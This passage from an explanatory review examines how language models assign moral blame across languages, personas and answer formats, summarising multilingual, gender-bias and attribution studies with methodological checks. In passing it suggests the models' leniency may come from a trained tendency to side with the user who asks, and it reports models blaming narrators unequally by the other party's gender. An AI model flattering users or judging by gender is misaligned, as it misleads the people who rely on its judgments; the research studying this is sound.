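The constant changed considerably with the reasoning language, but the order of the coefficients stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean an identical order). The models mostly kept the same priorities but judged more leniently, which looks more like a general change in severity than a Chinese conception of fault. However, the method is coarse and would miss, for example, a change in how much the models excuse accidents, because intention is not among the six considerations.

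Some of the explanations models give for their verdicts look culture-specific. In one Reddit dilemma, a woman learns through her husband's background check that her brother has a secret daughter, and she tells their parents. In English, a model blamed her for violating her brother's privacy. In Chinese, it cleared her because she had acted out of concern for truth and responsibility in the family. In another dilemma, a couple who have lost their apartment to their child's medical debts are staying with relatives, who object when they shower together. In English, a model blamed the hosts for imposing a needless restriction on guests under great stress. In Chinese, it cleared them, partly because shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese family culture". Li and colleagues chose these cases because the verdict and the considerations behind it changed so much, so the cases don't show how often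 such changes happen.

### More lenient than people

Even in English, the models were more lenient than the human baseline. On average they blamed the teller in 39.6% of the Reddit dilemmas, compared with 53.6% for the forum. Only Ernie, of the 13 models, blamed the teller more often than the forum did. On the Chinese dilemmas, all 13 blamed the teller less often than the human baseline, averaging 29.7% against 50%.

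These differences of 14 and 20 points are much larger than the 5.6-point fall between English and Chinese. They also set a minimum for disagreement about individual cases. If a model blames 30 of every 100 tellers and the standard blames 50, their verdicts must differ for at least 20.

The first baseline comes from the votes of Reddit users, who are not a representative sample of any country. For the second, Li and colleagues converted the options that CMoralEval marks as right into verdicts on the rewritten stories. The even split therefore depends on how they selected and rewrote the questions, and it doesn't show that Chinese people blame half of those who tell such stories.

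In both sets, the person asking for the verdict is also the person being judged, so the models' leniency may come from a tendency to side with the user. That tendency would be a product of training rather than of any society's view of blame.

### Would Chinese readers also be more lenient?

A shift meets the second condition only if it brings the model's verdicts closer to those of people in that society. Li and colleagues didn't ask Chinese readers about the Reddit dilemmas, so nobody knows whether the move towards leniency brought the models closer to Chinese opinion. Chinese readers might side with the parents who want a paternity test, because the family's money and descent are at stake, or they might expect the parents to look after a pregnant woman who may be carrying their grandchild. Since both are plausible, a verdict given in Chinese can't be assumed to reflect Chinese opinion.

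The Chinese dilemmas have an answer key that originated in China, and it blames the teller in 50% of the stories. Most models blamed the tellers less often than that in English, and even less often in Chinese. Reasoning in Chinese therefore moved their overall blame rates further from the only Chinese standard available. They could still have agreed with the key on more individual stories in Chinese, which overall blame rates don't measure.

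The evidence about people is thin, but it doesn't suggest that a model should become more lenient. In the studies by Park and colleagues, Asian Americans chose slightly harsher sentences than European Americans. However, Americans' sentences for crimes may be a poor guide to how people in China judge a family quarrel.

Bilingual people also judge some dilemmas differently in a foreign language, and Li and colleagues suggest that the models may behave similarly. The comparison gives little support to a cultural explanation. A Chinese user who writes to a model in Chinese is using their own language, so the relevant standard is how people judge in that language.

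### Six languages, each with its own judges

Farid and colleagues tested the direction of the change more directly, using dilemmas judged by native speakers. These came from UniMoral, one of their four datasets, which covers Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The first version of the study came out in September 2025, and the current version includes models from 2026. Farid and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. These models have 2 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and are smaller than the leading commercial models.

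The models mostly judged whether an act was permissible or chose between two actions. These judgments are related to blame but differ from it, since a person with a good excuse may not be to blame for an impermissible act. The score combines how often a model was right when it gave a particular answer with how often it gave that answer when it should have. If each answer is correct for half the questions, random guessing scores about 0.5 and always giving the same answer scores about 0.33.

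| Language | Agreement with that language's own majority (UniMoral) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

UniMoral has only 194 dilemmas per language, but the gap between English and Hindi is too large to be due to chance. English also ranked first on every dataset with English-language labels, where the questions in the other languages were translations.

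The exception was CMoralEval, the source of Li and colleagues' Chinese dilemmas. The models agreed with its Chinese labels best in Russian, scoring 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. But random guessing would score about 0.51 on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, so the order of the languages means little.

### Weak language skills and one-sided values

A UniMoral score of 0.32 in Hindi is too low to be mainly the result of models applying English speakers' values everywhere. A competent model with American values would do worse than a coin flip in Hindi only if Indian and American majorities disagreed about most dilemmas. Models could easily score that low if they often gave the same answer regardless of the dilemma, or gave no usable answer.

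Results for individual models support this explanation. One of the English-language datasets asks whether an act is clearly wrong by common-sense standards. On the questions translated from it, the smallest Qwen3.5 model scored 0.25 in Hindi and 0.94 in the original English. The next size up scored 0.73 in Hindi, and the one after that scored 0.92, as high as its English score. If Indian values had caused the low score, it would probably not have risen this much as the models improved.

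The largest Qwen3.5 model in the study shows a similar inconsistency between tasks. In Hindi, it scored 0.93 when judging whether claims about fairness were reasonable, but only 0.13 when judging whether an excuse released someone from a duty. Its English scores on the two tasks were 0.87 and 0.93. A score of 0.13 means nearly every answer was wrong or unusable. The likely cause is a problem with the wording, the answer format or the model's understanding of the task.

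Farid and colleagues give an example in which someone stops exercising with their trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking herself. The same model accepted this as a reasonable explanation in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish. In Hindi, it gave no answer that the researchers' software could read. In Arabic, it called the decision unreasonable because the trainer could no longer train effectively. That is a reason to stop exercising with her, so the model seems to have lost track of the question. Someone who only counted verdicts would record the Arabic answer as a moral disagreement, though it doesn't rely on an Arab view of obligation.

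Larger models didn't always do better. The largest Gemma 4 model did worse in Arabic and Hindi than some smaller ones, so size alone won't remove the differences between languages.

Poor language skills explain less of the gap for Spanish and Russian. On UniMoral, the models' answers in English, Spanish and Russian differed in only 9% to 13% of cases, but their agreement with local majorities fell from 0.75 in English to 0.63 in Spanish and 0.57 in Russian. If the dilemmas match across languages, as comparing the answers requires, the changed answers account for only part of that fall. Some of the rest probably arose because Spanish and Russian speakers judged differently from English speakers, while the models gave nearly the same verdicts in all three languages.

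Models often change their answers in Hindi and Arabic for reasons unrelated to local morality, and they may not change their answers enough in Spanish and Russian. Better language training could fix the first problem without fixing the second, because a model that understands Russian perfectly can still apply English speakers' standards.

### The reasons the models gave

Farid and colleagues also had a second model score how strongly each explanation from the largest Qwen3.5 model drew on each of ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on overall welfare, was the most prominent in every language except Hindi, with a share between 0.38 and 0.56. In Hindi, duty-based ethics came first with 0.38. An expert checked 40 of the explanations, half in English and half in Hindi, and the second model's scores were close to the expert's.

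The Hindi result fits some research that finds more emphasis on duty in South Asia. But the same model had trouble answering some of the Hindi questions, and those failures could have produced the emphasis on duty. The explanations in Chinese did not markedly emphasize harmony or the group, although a model that had absorbed the usual account of Chinese ethics might be expected to do so.

The prompts also account for part of the similarity between languages. Some told the model which ethical theory to use, for example by asking it to judge as an expert in utilitarian ethics, and the researchers used equivalent prompts in all six languages. Such instructions tend to make the explanations alike. A fairer test would not tell the model which reasons to use.

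Another comparison avoids this problem by using the values of the people who judged the UniMoral dilemmas. They had filled in a questionnaire about how much they cared about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. If the models followed local values, their choices should vary with these people's answers. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of the five values significantly predicted the models' choices. In English and Spanish, only fairness did, and its effect in one language was the opposite of its effect in the other. With 194 dilemmas per language, the comparison could have missed weak relationships but should have detected strong ones. The training texts that resemble the models' answers also differ between languages, a finding discussed with the evidence on what comes from the training text.

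### Attitudes in many countries

*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compares only one model with public opinion, but in far more languages. It uses 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which ask people in many countries how far they think various acts can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The acts include taking a bribe, cheating on taxes, divorce, euthanasia and political violence. The researchers put each question to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, ten times in each language the surveys had used. For each country, they averaged the ten answers in each language and weighted the languages by how many people there had answered the survey in each one.

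The model's answers varied substantially between languages, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The answers also showed a smaller gap between Western countries and the rest of the world than the surveys did. On divorce, abortion, homosexuality, euthanasia and casual sex, the answers for nearly all countries clustered in the range typical of Western ones. The variation between languages therefore did not reproduce the differences between the countries' populations.

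The pattern was different for other topics. GPT-4o mini condemned bribery, tax cheating, fare dodging and false benefit claims almost equally in every language, and more strongly than most populations did. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's answers did, and in many languages they were near the middle of the scale. Survey respondents rejected political violence nearly everywhere, so the variation in the model's answers can't come from imitating local opinion.

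The design limits how well any model could do. Mexicans, Argentines and Uruguayans all answered the survey in Spanish, so the model received the same questions and gave the same average answers for all three countries. The surveys used Arabic from Morocco to Iraq, and mostly English in Kenya. A model could summarize opinion among Spanish speakers as a whole very well and still be wrong about each Spanish-speaking country. To test whether it can distinguish Mexican from Argentine views, researchers would have to name the country in the prompt.

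The survey questions are also about kinds of act rather than particular people, which may explain why GPT-4o mini was stricter than the public about bribes and taxes while the models that Li and colleagues tested were more lenient than Reddit users. A survey question about bribery describes no pressures or excuses, whereas someone who writes to a forum usually explains their reasons. The two studies used different models, so comparing their results is only suggestive. The same model might rate embezzlement as never justifiable in each of the six languages that Farid and colleagues tested, and still find the bookkeeper not at fault after he describes his debts.

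## Whether a changed answer is a changed judgment

A model can answer "yes" in one language and "no" in another while judging the case the same way. Languages have different conventions for answering questions, and models also have biases, such as a tendency to answer "no" or pick the second option. A researcher who only counts answers can mistake these conventions and biases for cultural differences.

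### What "yes" means after a negative question

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm appoints a new director after the theft, and someone asks, "Isn't he to blame?" "Yes" means he is to blame under what linguists call a polarity convention, but it means he is not to blame under an agreement convention, which the Japanese *hai* follows.

| Reply to "Isn't he to blame?" | Polarity convention | Agreement convention |
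|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | He is to blame | He is not to blame |
| "No" | He is not to blame | He is to blame |

Linguists usually place English in the first group, though speakers of one language may use either convention depending on wording and context. The models Huang and colleagues tested varied in the same way. In English, 99% of usable replies followed the polarity convention when the question began "Don't you think", but only 22% did when it took the form "Do you not agree with what he did?" For a Japanese question meaning "Do you not oppose it?", Claude Opus 5 and two other models mostly followed the polarity convention, while GPT-6 luna and two others mostly followed the agreement convention. Using a separate scoring rule for each language would therefore still misclassify many answers.

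### A million replies to the same stories

The October 2026 study covers 1.1 million replies from eight models. It used up to 105 short stories in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and 45 in Korean and French. Most of the stories came from a standard set that English speakers had already rated for wrongness. The questions were about whether an act was wrong or whether the model opposed it, so they measured disapproval more than blame.

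The models replied by writing a freely worded sentence, starting a sentence with "yes" or "no", or choosing a letter that stood for a full statement such as "I oppose what Elsa did". Huang and colleagues interpreted each yes-or-no reply twice, once by applying a fixed rule to the opening word and once by having a language model record what the whole sentence asserted.

They also named each side in turn, asking both "Was it wrong?" and "Was it right?" Let $q_w$ be the share of clear replies that condemn the act when the question says "wrong", and $q_r$ the share that condemn it when the question says "right". The judgment $s$ and the bias $b$ are then:

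$$s = \frac{q_w + q_r}{2} \qquad\qquad b = \frac{q_w - q_r}{2}$$

If a model condemns an act in 70% of its replies to "Was it wrong?" and 90% of its replies to "Was it right?", its judgment score is the average, 80%, and its bias is half the difference, −10 points. A negative bias means the model leans toward "no", which condemns the act when the question is "Was it right?". Every model leaned this way in every language when it answered plain questions with "yes" or "no". The average bias was −11 points, so the two wordings gave results about 22 points apart. The size of the bias depended on the combination of model and language. A researcher who asked only "Was it wrong?" could therefore mistake a stronger bias toward "no" in one language for more lenient moral judgment.

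Huang and colleagues compared two ways of reading replies by correlating the scores each gave to the same stories. The table gives medians over the 48 combinations of model and language.

| Comparison | Correlation | Average difference per story (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening word and whole sentence, plain question | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Opening word and whole sentence, negative question | 0.67 | 0.25 |
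| Whole sentence that had to open with "yes" or "no", and free sentence, negative question | 0.94 | 0.07 |

The first two rows each compare two readings of the same replies, so the differences come from the reading. In the third row, having to begin with "yes" or "no" hardly changed the judgment in the rest of the sentence. The models had kept their judgments, but the fixed rule had misread the opening word.

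That error could badly distort a comparison with people. When the researchers read only the opening word of each answer, the models' average correlation with the English speakers' ratings fell from 0.60 for plain questions to 0.25 for negative ones. With free-sentence answers, the correlation was 0.63 for both kinds of question.

With plain questions and lettered statements, the differences between languages were modest. The same model's scores in two languages correlated at 0.88 on average, compared with 0.81 for two different models in the same language. Changing the language moved a model's score by an average of 0.10 per story, about as much as switching from free sentences to lettered statements within one language.

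This seems to conflict with the test on Reddit dilemmas, in which changing one language reversed nearly a fifth of verdicts. But the Reddit stories are longer and often describe close cases, whereas many of the newer study's short stories describe acts that every model condemns. Five of its eight models also answered without reasoning first, so the study could not detect most of whatever effect the reasoning language has. Because only English speakers had rated the stories, the study also doesn't show whether the models' judgments were right for speakers of the other five languages.

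### Answering as someone from another country

A persona prompt avoids some of these problems because the question can stay in English. But a model may express the persona's values and still judge people as it usually does.

Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, tested this with gender bias rather than national bias. They took 11,270 conflicts from the same Reddit forum, each between the narrator and one other person. GPT-4o rewrote every post in four versions, one for each combination of the two people's genders. Four models then decided whether the narrator was at fault.

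The models were somewhat more lenient towards female narrators, but the other person's gender mattered more. GPT-5 mini blamed male narrators in 14% of posts when the other person was a man and in 23% when the other person was a woman. In one post, the narrator refuses to move near his partner's university because the degree doesn't seem worth the extra rent and debt. Three of the models cleared him when the partner was his boyfriend and blamed him when it was his girlfriend. Swapping genders in a romantic post also changes whether the couple is gay or straight, but all four models showed the same bias in 6,855 posts about other relationships.

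For the cultural test, Sharma and colleagues gave the models 766 of the posts and told them to answer as a person, a man or a woman from each of 19 countries. In all 57 comparisons, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen-32B were significantly more likely to blame the narrator for a conflict with a woman. The fourth model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, cleared nearly everyone, so its verdicts changed too rarely to compare.

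Krys and colleagues found in 2018 that people's tendency to rate women more favourably than men is weaker in societies where the sexes are more equal. If the personas had reproduced real differences between countries, the models' bias might have varied in the same way, but it showed no such pattern across personas from countries as different as Norway and Pakistan. The comparison is imperfect because rating women favourably isn't the same as blaming someone who is in conflict with a woman, and 19 countries is a small sample.

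The researchers also gave the personas a questionnaire about 57 values, such as obedience and social justice, and compared the personas' priorities with those of people in each country. They point out that matching a country's values doesn't show that a model judges as its people do. A model told to answer as a Pakistani woman might rank tradition highly but still judge the dilemma about the degree as it would without that instruction.

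The results do not show that people in all 19 countries share the bias, because nobody in those countries judged the rewritten posts, which came from an English-language and largely Western forum. People in some of those countries may well be harsher on someone who wrongs a woman, and the models' answers would then match their judgments, even if only by coincidence. A persona could also have changed the size of the bias or the model's overall severity without reversing the bias.

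### Changing the language or naming the culture

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) compares the two methods. The researchers put 63 questions from two international surveys of values to ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, in 11 languages. They collected 332,640 replies in late 2024 and April 2025. Some prompts were in the local language and asked only for a human perspective. Others asked for the perspective of a person from a particular country, such as Iran, in either English or the local language. The table shows how well differences between the models' answers for the 11 countries matched differences between those countries' populations.

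| Prompt | Average correlation, Hofstede survey | Average correlation, World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| English, with a named culture | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Local language, with a named culture | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Local language only | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Changing only the prompt's language moved the answers about as much as naming a culture in English did, but the changes corresponded much less to what people in those countries think. Counting how often answers differ between languages would therefore greatly overstate how much local opinion the models had picked up.

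When the researchers instead compared each country's whole set of answers with the models', naming the culture in the local language produced a slightly closer match than naming it in English (0.57 against 0.55). When the prompt used the local language without naming the culture, the figure was 0.47. But whichever country the prompt named, the models' answers tended to resemble those of people in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. When the models answered in English as an Indian person, their answers correlated at 0.20 with Indians' answers and 0.72 with Americans'. When they answered as an Arab person, the correlation with Indians' answers was higher, at 0.57.

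A persona can also improve a score for reasons unrelated to the country it names. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), cultural prompts brought seven of eight models closer overall to the values of six countries. But asking for a French perspective reduced the models' distance from American values by 11.5%, almost as much as asking for an American one (13.2%). Researchers need to check that personas from other countries don't produce the same improvement before attributing it to the named country.

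Other research finds more benefit from prompting in the local language. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that changing the prompt language significantly improved the match with opinion in the corresponding country. The gains were modest in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), which asked models to predict how people in different societies would rate everyday behaviour. With English prompts, the models understated the differences between societies. Local-language prompts removed 22% to 69% of that shortfall, but reduced the error within each society by at most 0.11 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Most of this evidence suggests that prompting in the local language helps a little, but less than naming the culture does.

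The two methods also measure different things. A persona prompt tests what a model assumes about a country, and some of those assumptions are crude. Asked to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini 1.5 Pro described leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields. A local-language prompt tests how a model treats users who write in that language without saying where they live, so it is more relevant to someone who asks in Korean whether the bookkeeper's parents should apologise.

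### How far scores depend on the format

Khan and colleagues found that a test's format affects the results even when the test doesn't ask about values directly. In a simulated hiring task, models chose between cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting cultural styles. Requiring the models to explain themselves before giving a rating strongly affected their preference between long-term and short-term outlooks, but barely affected their preference between attitudes to hierarchy. Telling a model that it was a job applicant or a career coach instead of a hiring manager also changed some preferences.

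In the same study, grouping countries by one or two cultural dimensions predicted their grouping on all six about as poorly as chance, whether the data came from people or from models. A model that matches Koreans' views on hierarchy therefore may not match their views on a grandson's responsibility.

Some findings hold when the format changes. Models still understated cultural differences in everyday norms when researchers replaced the original scale with one from 0 to 100. Among the newer models that Huang and colleagues tested, scores from different question forms and answer formats generally correlated above 0.9, except for scores based on the opening words of replies to negative questions. However, a correlation can stay high even if every score rises, so a model may still be more severe in one format than in another. The average shifts between languages carried over less well from lettered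 statements to free sentences, so a language that made a model look harsher in one format might not do so in the other.

### Checks for a sound study

Before attributing a changed answer to culture, researchers should make at least these checks:

- Ask each question in several wordings, name each side in turn and vary the order of the options. When Huang and colleagues changed only the pair of terms, for example from "wrong" and "right" to "oppose" and "support", a model's lettered answers in the same language correlated at 0.82. A difference between languages means little if rewording the question in one language produces a difference as large.
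- Translate the material back into the original language and have native speakers read it. An automatic screen that included back-translation flagged 184 of the translated stories in the same study, and the researchers withheld 71 of them after reading them. Official translations need checking too. As *LLMs and Cultural Values* points out, a survey question about "casual sex" refers in German to frequently changing partners and in Arabic to sex outside marriage.
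- Have native speakers label what a sample of the replies asserts. Such readers agreed with the automatic reading of 95.5% of 400 replies in Chinese, English, German and Japanese, but nobody did this for Korean or French. These labels test only the scoring and don't supply a human baseline.
- Put each prompt to the model several times. In the survey study, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave its most common answer in about 94% of repeated runs and Llama 3.1 70B in about 76%. A single run is a much weaker basis for comparing languages with the second model.
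- Ask for full-sentence answers and record those that take no side. In the study of short stories, 99% of lettered answers took a side, compared with 85% of free sentences, so forced choices can hide doubt. Refusals matter too. In the survey study, GPT-4 gave a usable answer to 91% of the English prompts that asked only for a human perspective but to only 36% of the Persian ones, so its averages in the two languages cover different sets of replies.

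With this many wordings, formats and languages, a researcher could create an apparent cultural difference by reporting only the combinations that produce one. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register their design and analysis before collecting answers.

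## Blaming the person or the situation

People tend to blame a wrongdoer more when they attribute the act to his character than when they attribute it to his circumstances. If models cite circumstances more often in Chinese than in English, that could help explain why they cleared more of the Reddit posters of blame in Chinese.

Morris and Peng found in 1994 that Chinese people were more likely than Americans to explain a murder by circumstances such as stress or social pressure, while Americans more often cited the murderer's personality or mental illness. Students in the two countries differed in the same way when explaining the movements of a cartoon fish, and a 2024 replication found similar differences, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*.

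Not every internal cause increases blame, however. Mental illness counts as an internal cause in this research, yet people in Los Angeles largely excused a mentally ill man who hit someone. Blame also depends on whether the person could control the cause. *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard scheme with two internal causes of success or failure (effort and ability) and two external ones (luck and task difficulty). People can usually control their effort but not their ability, so a student who fails because he didn't study is easier to blame than one who lacked the ability. A test that only classifies causes as internal or external will miss this difference.

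### More situational answers in Chinese

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, tested whether Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 and a November 2023 version of GPT-4 reproduce the contrast between Chinese and American explanations of behaviour. Dolan (2026) reports in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* that the researchers gave the models each task 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese, starting afresh each time. In the attribution task, the models read short stories about people's behaviour and rated how far personality and environment had caused it. They attributed behaviour more to the situation in Chinese and more to personality in English.

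Six other tasks showed a similar pattern. For example, in Chinese the models chose pairs of circles that overlapped more to represent a person's relationship with relatives or colleagues, and gave a higher probability that two fighting kindergarteners would become lovers as adults. Lu and colleagues see these answers as signs of a more interdependent view of people and a more holistic style of thinking. They think the models reproduce patterns in their training text, and don't claim that the models have a culture as people do.

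Lu and Zhang describe the effects across the study as medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. Those standards come from research on people and can mislead when applied to a model. The usual measure, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the answers. In a human study the answers come from different people, but here they come from repeated runs of one model, and their spread can be very narrow. If changing the language moves a rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale and the answers have a standard deviation of 1, *d* is 0.2, which is usually called small. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the same shift gives a *d* of 0.8, which is usually called large.

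The attribution task had 12 stories, so 100 runs show how consistently the models answered those 12 but not whether they would answer others the same way.

### A reply with eight models

In October 2025, Sun and Wang replied in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* that the pattern depends on the model and the task. They tested eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and ERNIE 4.5. In the attribution task, the models read 30 stories in each language and rated four statements per story from 1 to 7. Overall, the language made no significant difference (p = 0.25, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time).

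The overall result hides differences between models. Qwen3's average rating was 0.57 points higher in Chinese. GPT-4.1's and ERNIE 4.5's were each about 0.18 lower, and both differences were statistically significant. The other five models' averages each differed by less than 0.04 between languages. So GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5, the newer versions of the two models that Lu and colleagues had tested, still responded to language, though only slightly.

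It is hard to tell in which direction they moved because Sun and Wang report a single average for each model and don't separate agreement with trait explanations from agreement with situational ones. If the average covers both kinds, it could stay the same even when a model shifts from one toward the other. Suppose a model's rating of trait explanations falls from 5 to 4.5 in Chinese while its rating of situational ones rises from 4 to 4.5. The model has shifted toward situational explanations, but its average is 4.5 in both languages. Sun and Wang published their data, so other researchers could check this.

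The instructions may also have weakened any effect of language. According to Sun and Wang's summary of the attribution task, the prompts told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person". Lu and colleagues had found that a very similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones, so using a Chinese persona in both languages could remove the difference the test is meant to detect. Sun and Wang also ran a version without a persona and found no significant difference between the two versions, which counts against this explanation. But they give detailed results only for the version with a persona.

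Another problem with their sample prompt is that it discourages the assumptions attribution tasks are meant to reveal, those people make when a story leaves the cause open. They ask the model to rate four statements and give reasons that weigh personal against environmental factors, which appears to fit the task. But they also tell it not to assume anything about a person's culture, traits or environment that the story doesn't state, and to give the neutral rating of 4 when the evidence is insufficient. A model that followed these instructions carefully would give similar neutral ratings in both languages.

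Unlike Lu and colleagues, Sun and Wang also required the models to justify each rating in 20 to 50 words. They had to write new stories because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs. The reply therefore tests the same idea but does not repeat the same experiment. It improves on the original by using a wider range of models and stories and by sharing its materials more openly.

Sun and Wang sent their criticisms to *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study. They say the journal declined to publish the criticisms because it did not think they clarified the study or challenged its conclusions strongly enough. The journal was judging whether the reply merited publication, so its decision is weak evidence about which side is right.

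Both results could be correct. GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 may well have shifted on the original 12 stories, while most newer models don't shift on a different set with stricter instructions. In that case, the original finding would be real but would fail the test of stability.

Sun and Wang are less convincing when they argue that a model's apparent cultural tendency isn't intrinsic because a short instruction about the model's role can change it. Cues can change people's explanations too. Wang and colleagues showed college students in mainland China images of either Chinese or American culture. The students gave more external explanations after the Chinese images and more internal ones after the American images. Adults born before China's opening to foreign business in 1978 did not respond in this way. Few would conclude from the students' responses that they had no culture, and a model's sensitivity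 to a cue likewise can't settle whether it has learned a culture's way of explaining conduct.

The findings about students also complicate the human baseline, because an "average Chinese person" could be a student whose explanations vary with the setting or an older adult whose explanations don't.

### A worker who is always late

A third study found a small effect of language. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, gave GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 a story about an employee who keeps arriving late and asked them to rate ten possible reasons from 1 to 7. Each model answered 100 times in each language. The researchers averaged the ratings into one score for individual causes and another for collective ones, which they treat as situational.

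| | Lu, Song and Zhang | Sun and Wang | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 | Eight, including GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5 | GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 |
| Attribution stories | 12 | 30 | 1 |
| Result in Chinese compared with English | More situational explanations | No overall change, but three models' ratings shifted | Slightly less individual and more collective explanations |

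The average score for individual causes was 4.68 in Chinese and 4.74 in English. For collective causes, it was 3.05 in Chinese and 2.93 in English. Both differences are statistically significant and in the same direction as the human contrast, but they are tiny. The models rated individual causes well above collective ones in both languages, and the gap was only about a tenth smaller in Chinese (1.63 points) than in English (1.81).

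Even the small fall in ratings for individual causes came from ERNIE, whose score fell from 4.84 in English to 4.66 in Chinese. GPT-4o's score barely changed (4.65 and 4.70). ERNIE also rated both individual and situational causes higher than GPT-4o did, which looks more like a general tendency to give high ratings than a Chinese preference for situational explanations.

If Chinese prompts brought out a general Chinese style of thinking, it should have appeared in the other tasks too. In one task, the models chose which two of three things belong together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. East Asians are more likely to pair the seagull with the sky, and Americans to pair it with the dog. ERNIE made fewer East Asian-style pairings in Chinese than in English. Switching from English to Chinese therefore moved its groupings and its explanations of the late worker in opposite directions relative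 to the human pattern.

These three studies compare languages associated with different cultures, but none gave its attribution stories to Chinese and American participants, so they rely on earlier research for what a Chinese or American answer would be. They also didn't ask the models how much to blame anyone. If the blame a model assigned depended on its explanations as strongly as it did for European Americans in Park and colleagues' study, a 0.12-point shift in those explanations would change the blame by less than 0.05. The scales differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that shifts like those in Hu and colleagues' study are too small to explain the more lenient verdicts in Chinese.

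A better test would give a model the bookkeeper's case in Chinese and in English, and record its explanation separately from how much it blames the bookkeeper. Researchers could then change the facts, for example by adding threats from creditors, and see whether the blame falls by the same amount in both languages.

### Who is at fault when a team fails

Models may also differ from people in ways unrelated to culture. *Actual or counterfactual?* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models with people on a task in which two contestants try to lift a box together. Each contestant chooses how much effort to make and applies a force equal to their strength multiplied by their effort. The team succeeds if their combined force at least equals the box's weight. The models and the people then gave each contestant credit for a success or blame for a failure.

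Suppose the box weighs 8. Anna has a strength of 10 but uses only 30% of it, so her force is 3. Ben has a strength of 3 and uses all of it, so his force is also 3. Their combined force is 6, and they fail. Two simple rules assign the blame differently:

$$\text{Force rule: } B \propto F_{\max} - F \qquad\qquad \text{Effort rule: } B \propto E_{\max} - E$$

B is a contestant's blame, F is their force and E is their effort. Under the force rule, Anna and Ben are equally to blame because they applied the same force. Under the effort rule, only Anna is to blame, because Ben did all he could.

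People might also ask what could have gone differently. Anna could have lifted the box by raising her effort from 30% to 50%, whereas Ben had no more effort to give. A combined rule, which adds this kind of reasoning about both contestants to the effort rule, fits people's judgments best. The force rule fits most of the models best. The table shows how closely five of the models followed the force rule and the combined rule, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

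| Model | Blame: force rule | Blame: combined rule | Credit: force rule | Credit: combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.38 | −0.33 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The two rules fit the models' credit for successes about equally well in most cases and differ mainly in how well they fit blame for failures. GPT-3.5's negative correlations mean that it tended to blame the contestants who had contributed more. Within each family, larger models generally came closer to people's judgments of failure. All ten models are now old, and newer ones may give effort more weight.

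The study has one set of human judgments and doesn't vary the country or the language, so it can't show whether people elsewhere would excuse Ben as readily. It does identify a possible source of error in studies that compare cultures. If a model gives effort too little weight in every language, it will disagree with any population that excuses people who tried their best. A researcher with data from only one such population could mistake that general failing for a cultural mismatch.

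Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, had a model judge its own part in a shared outcome. Pairs of players chose how far to venture for food. Going farther offered larger rewards but a greater risk of capture by a predator. The midpoint of their choices determined where they went. After each round, both players divided the credit or blame between themselves and their partner. The researchers compared 800 agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B with instructions to be cautious, neutral or bold, with 764 people who had played the same game.

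On a scale from 0 to 1, people claimed 0.081 more credit for successes than blame for failures, and the agents claimed 0.031 more. Both took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice. Among people, the riskier choice mattered more for blame after a capture than for credit after a success, while among the agents it mattered less. As in the lifting task, the model differed from people in how it judged failure.

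This study doesn't compare cultures either, though its method could. According to *Experimental priming of independent and interdependent activity* (2017), early studies found that Western participants tended to rate themselves unrealistically highly, but East Asian participants often show little or none of this tendency. If this difference extends to credit and blame, people in Tokyo might divide responsibility more evenly than people in Los Angeles. Researchers could then check whether the judgments of agents playing in Japanese move towards those of the people in Tokyo.

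### The identity of the person judged

A model can also explain the same conduct differently depending on who did it. Raj and colleagues gave three models about 140,000 prompts in which people succeed or fail at something, such as a programming class. They used names and labels to indicate each person's gender, race, religion or one of 15 nationalities. The models assigned a probability to each of the four causes, and the researchers calculated:

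$$d = (p_{\text{effort}} + p_{\text{ability}}) - (p_{\text{difficulty}} + p_{\text{luck}})$$

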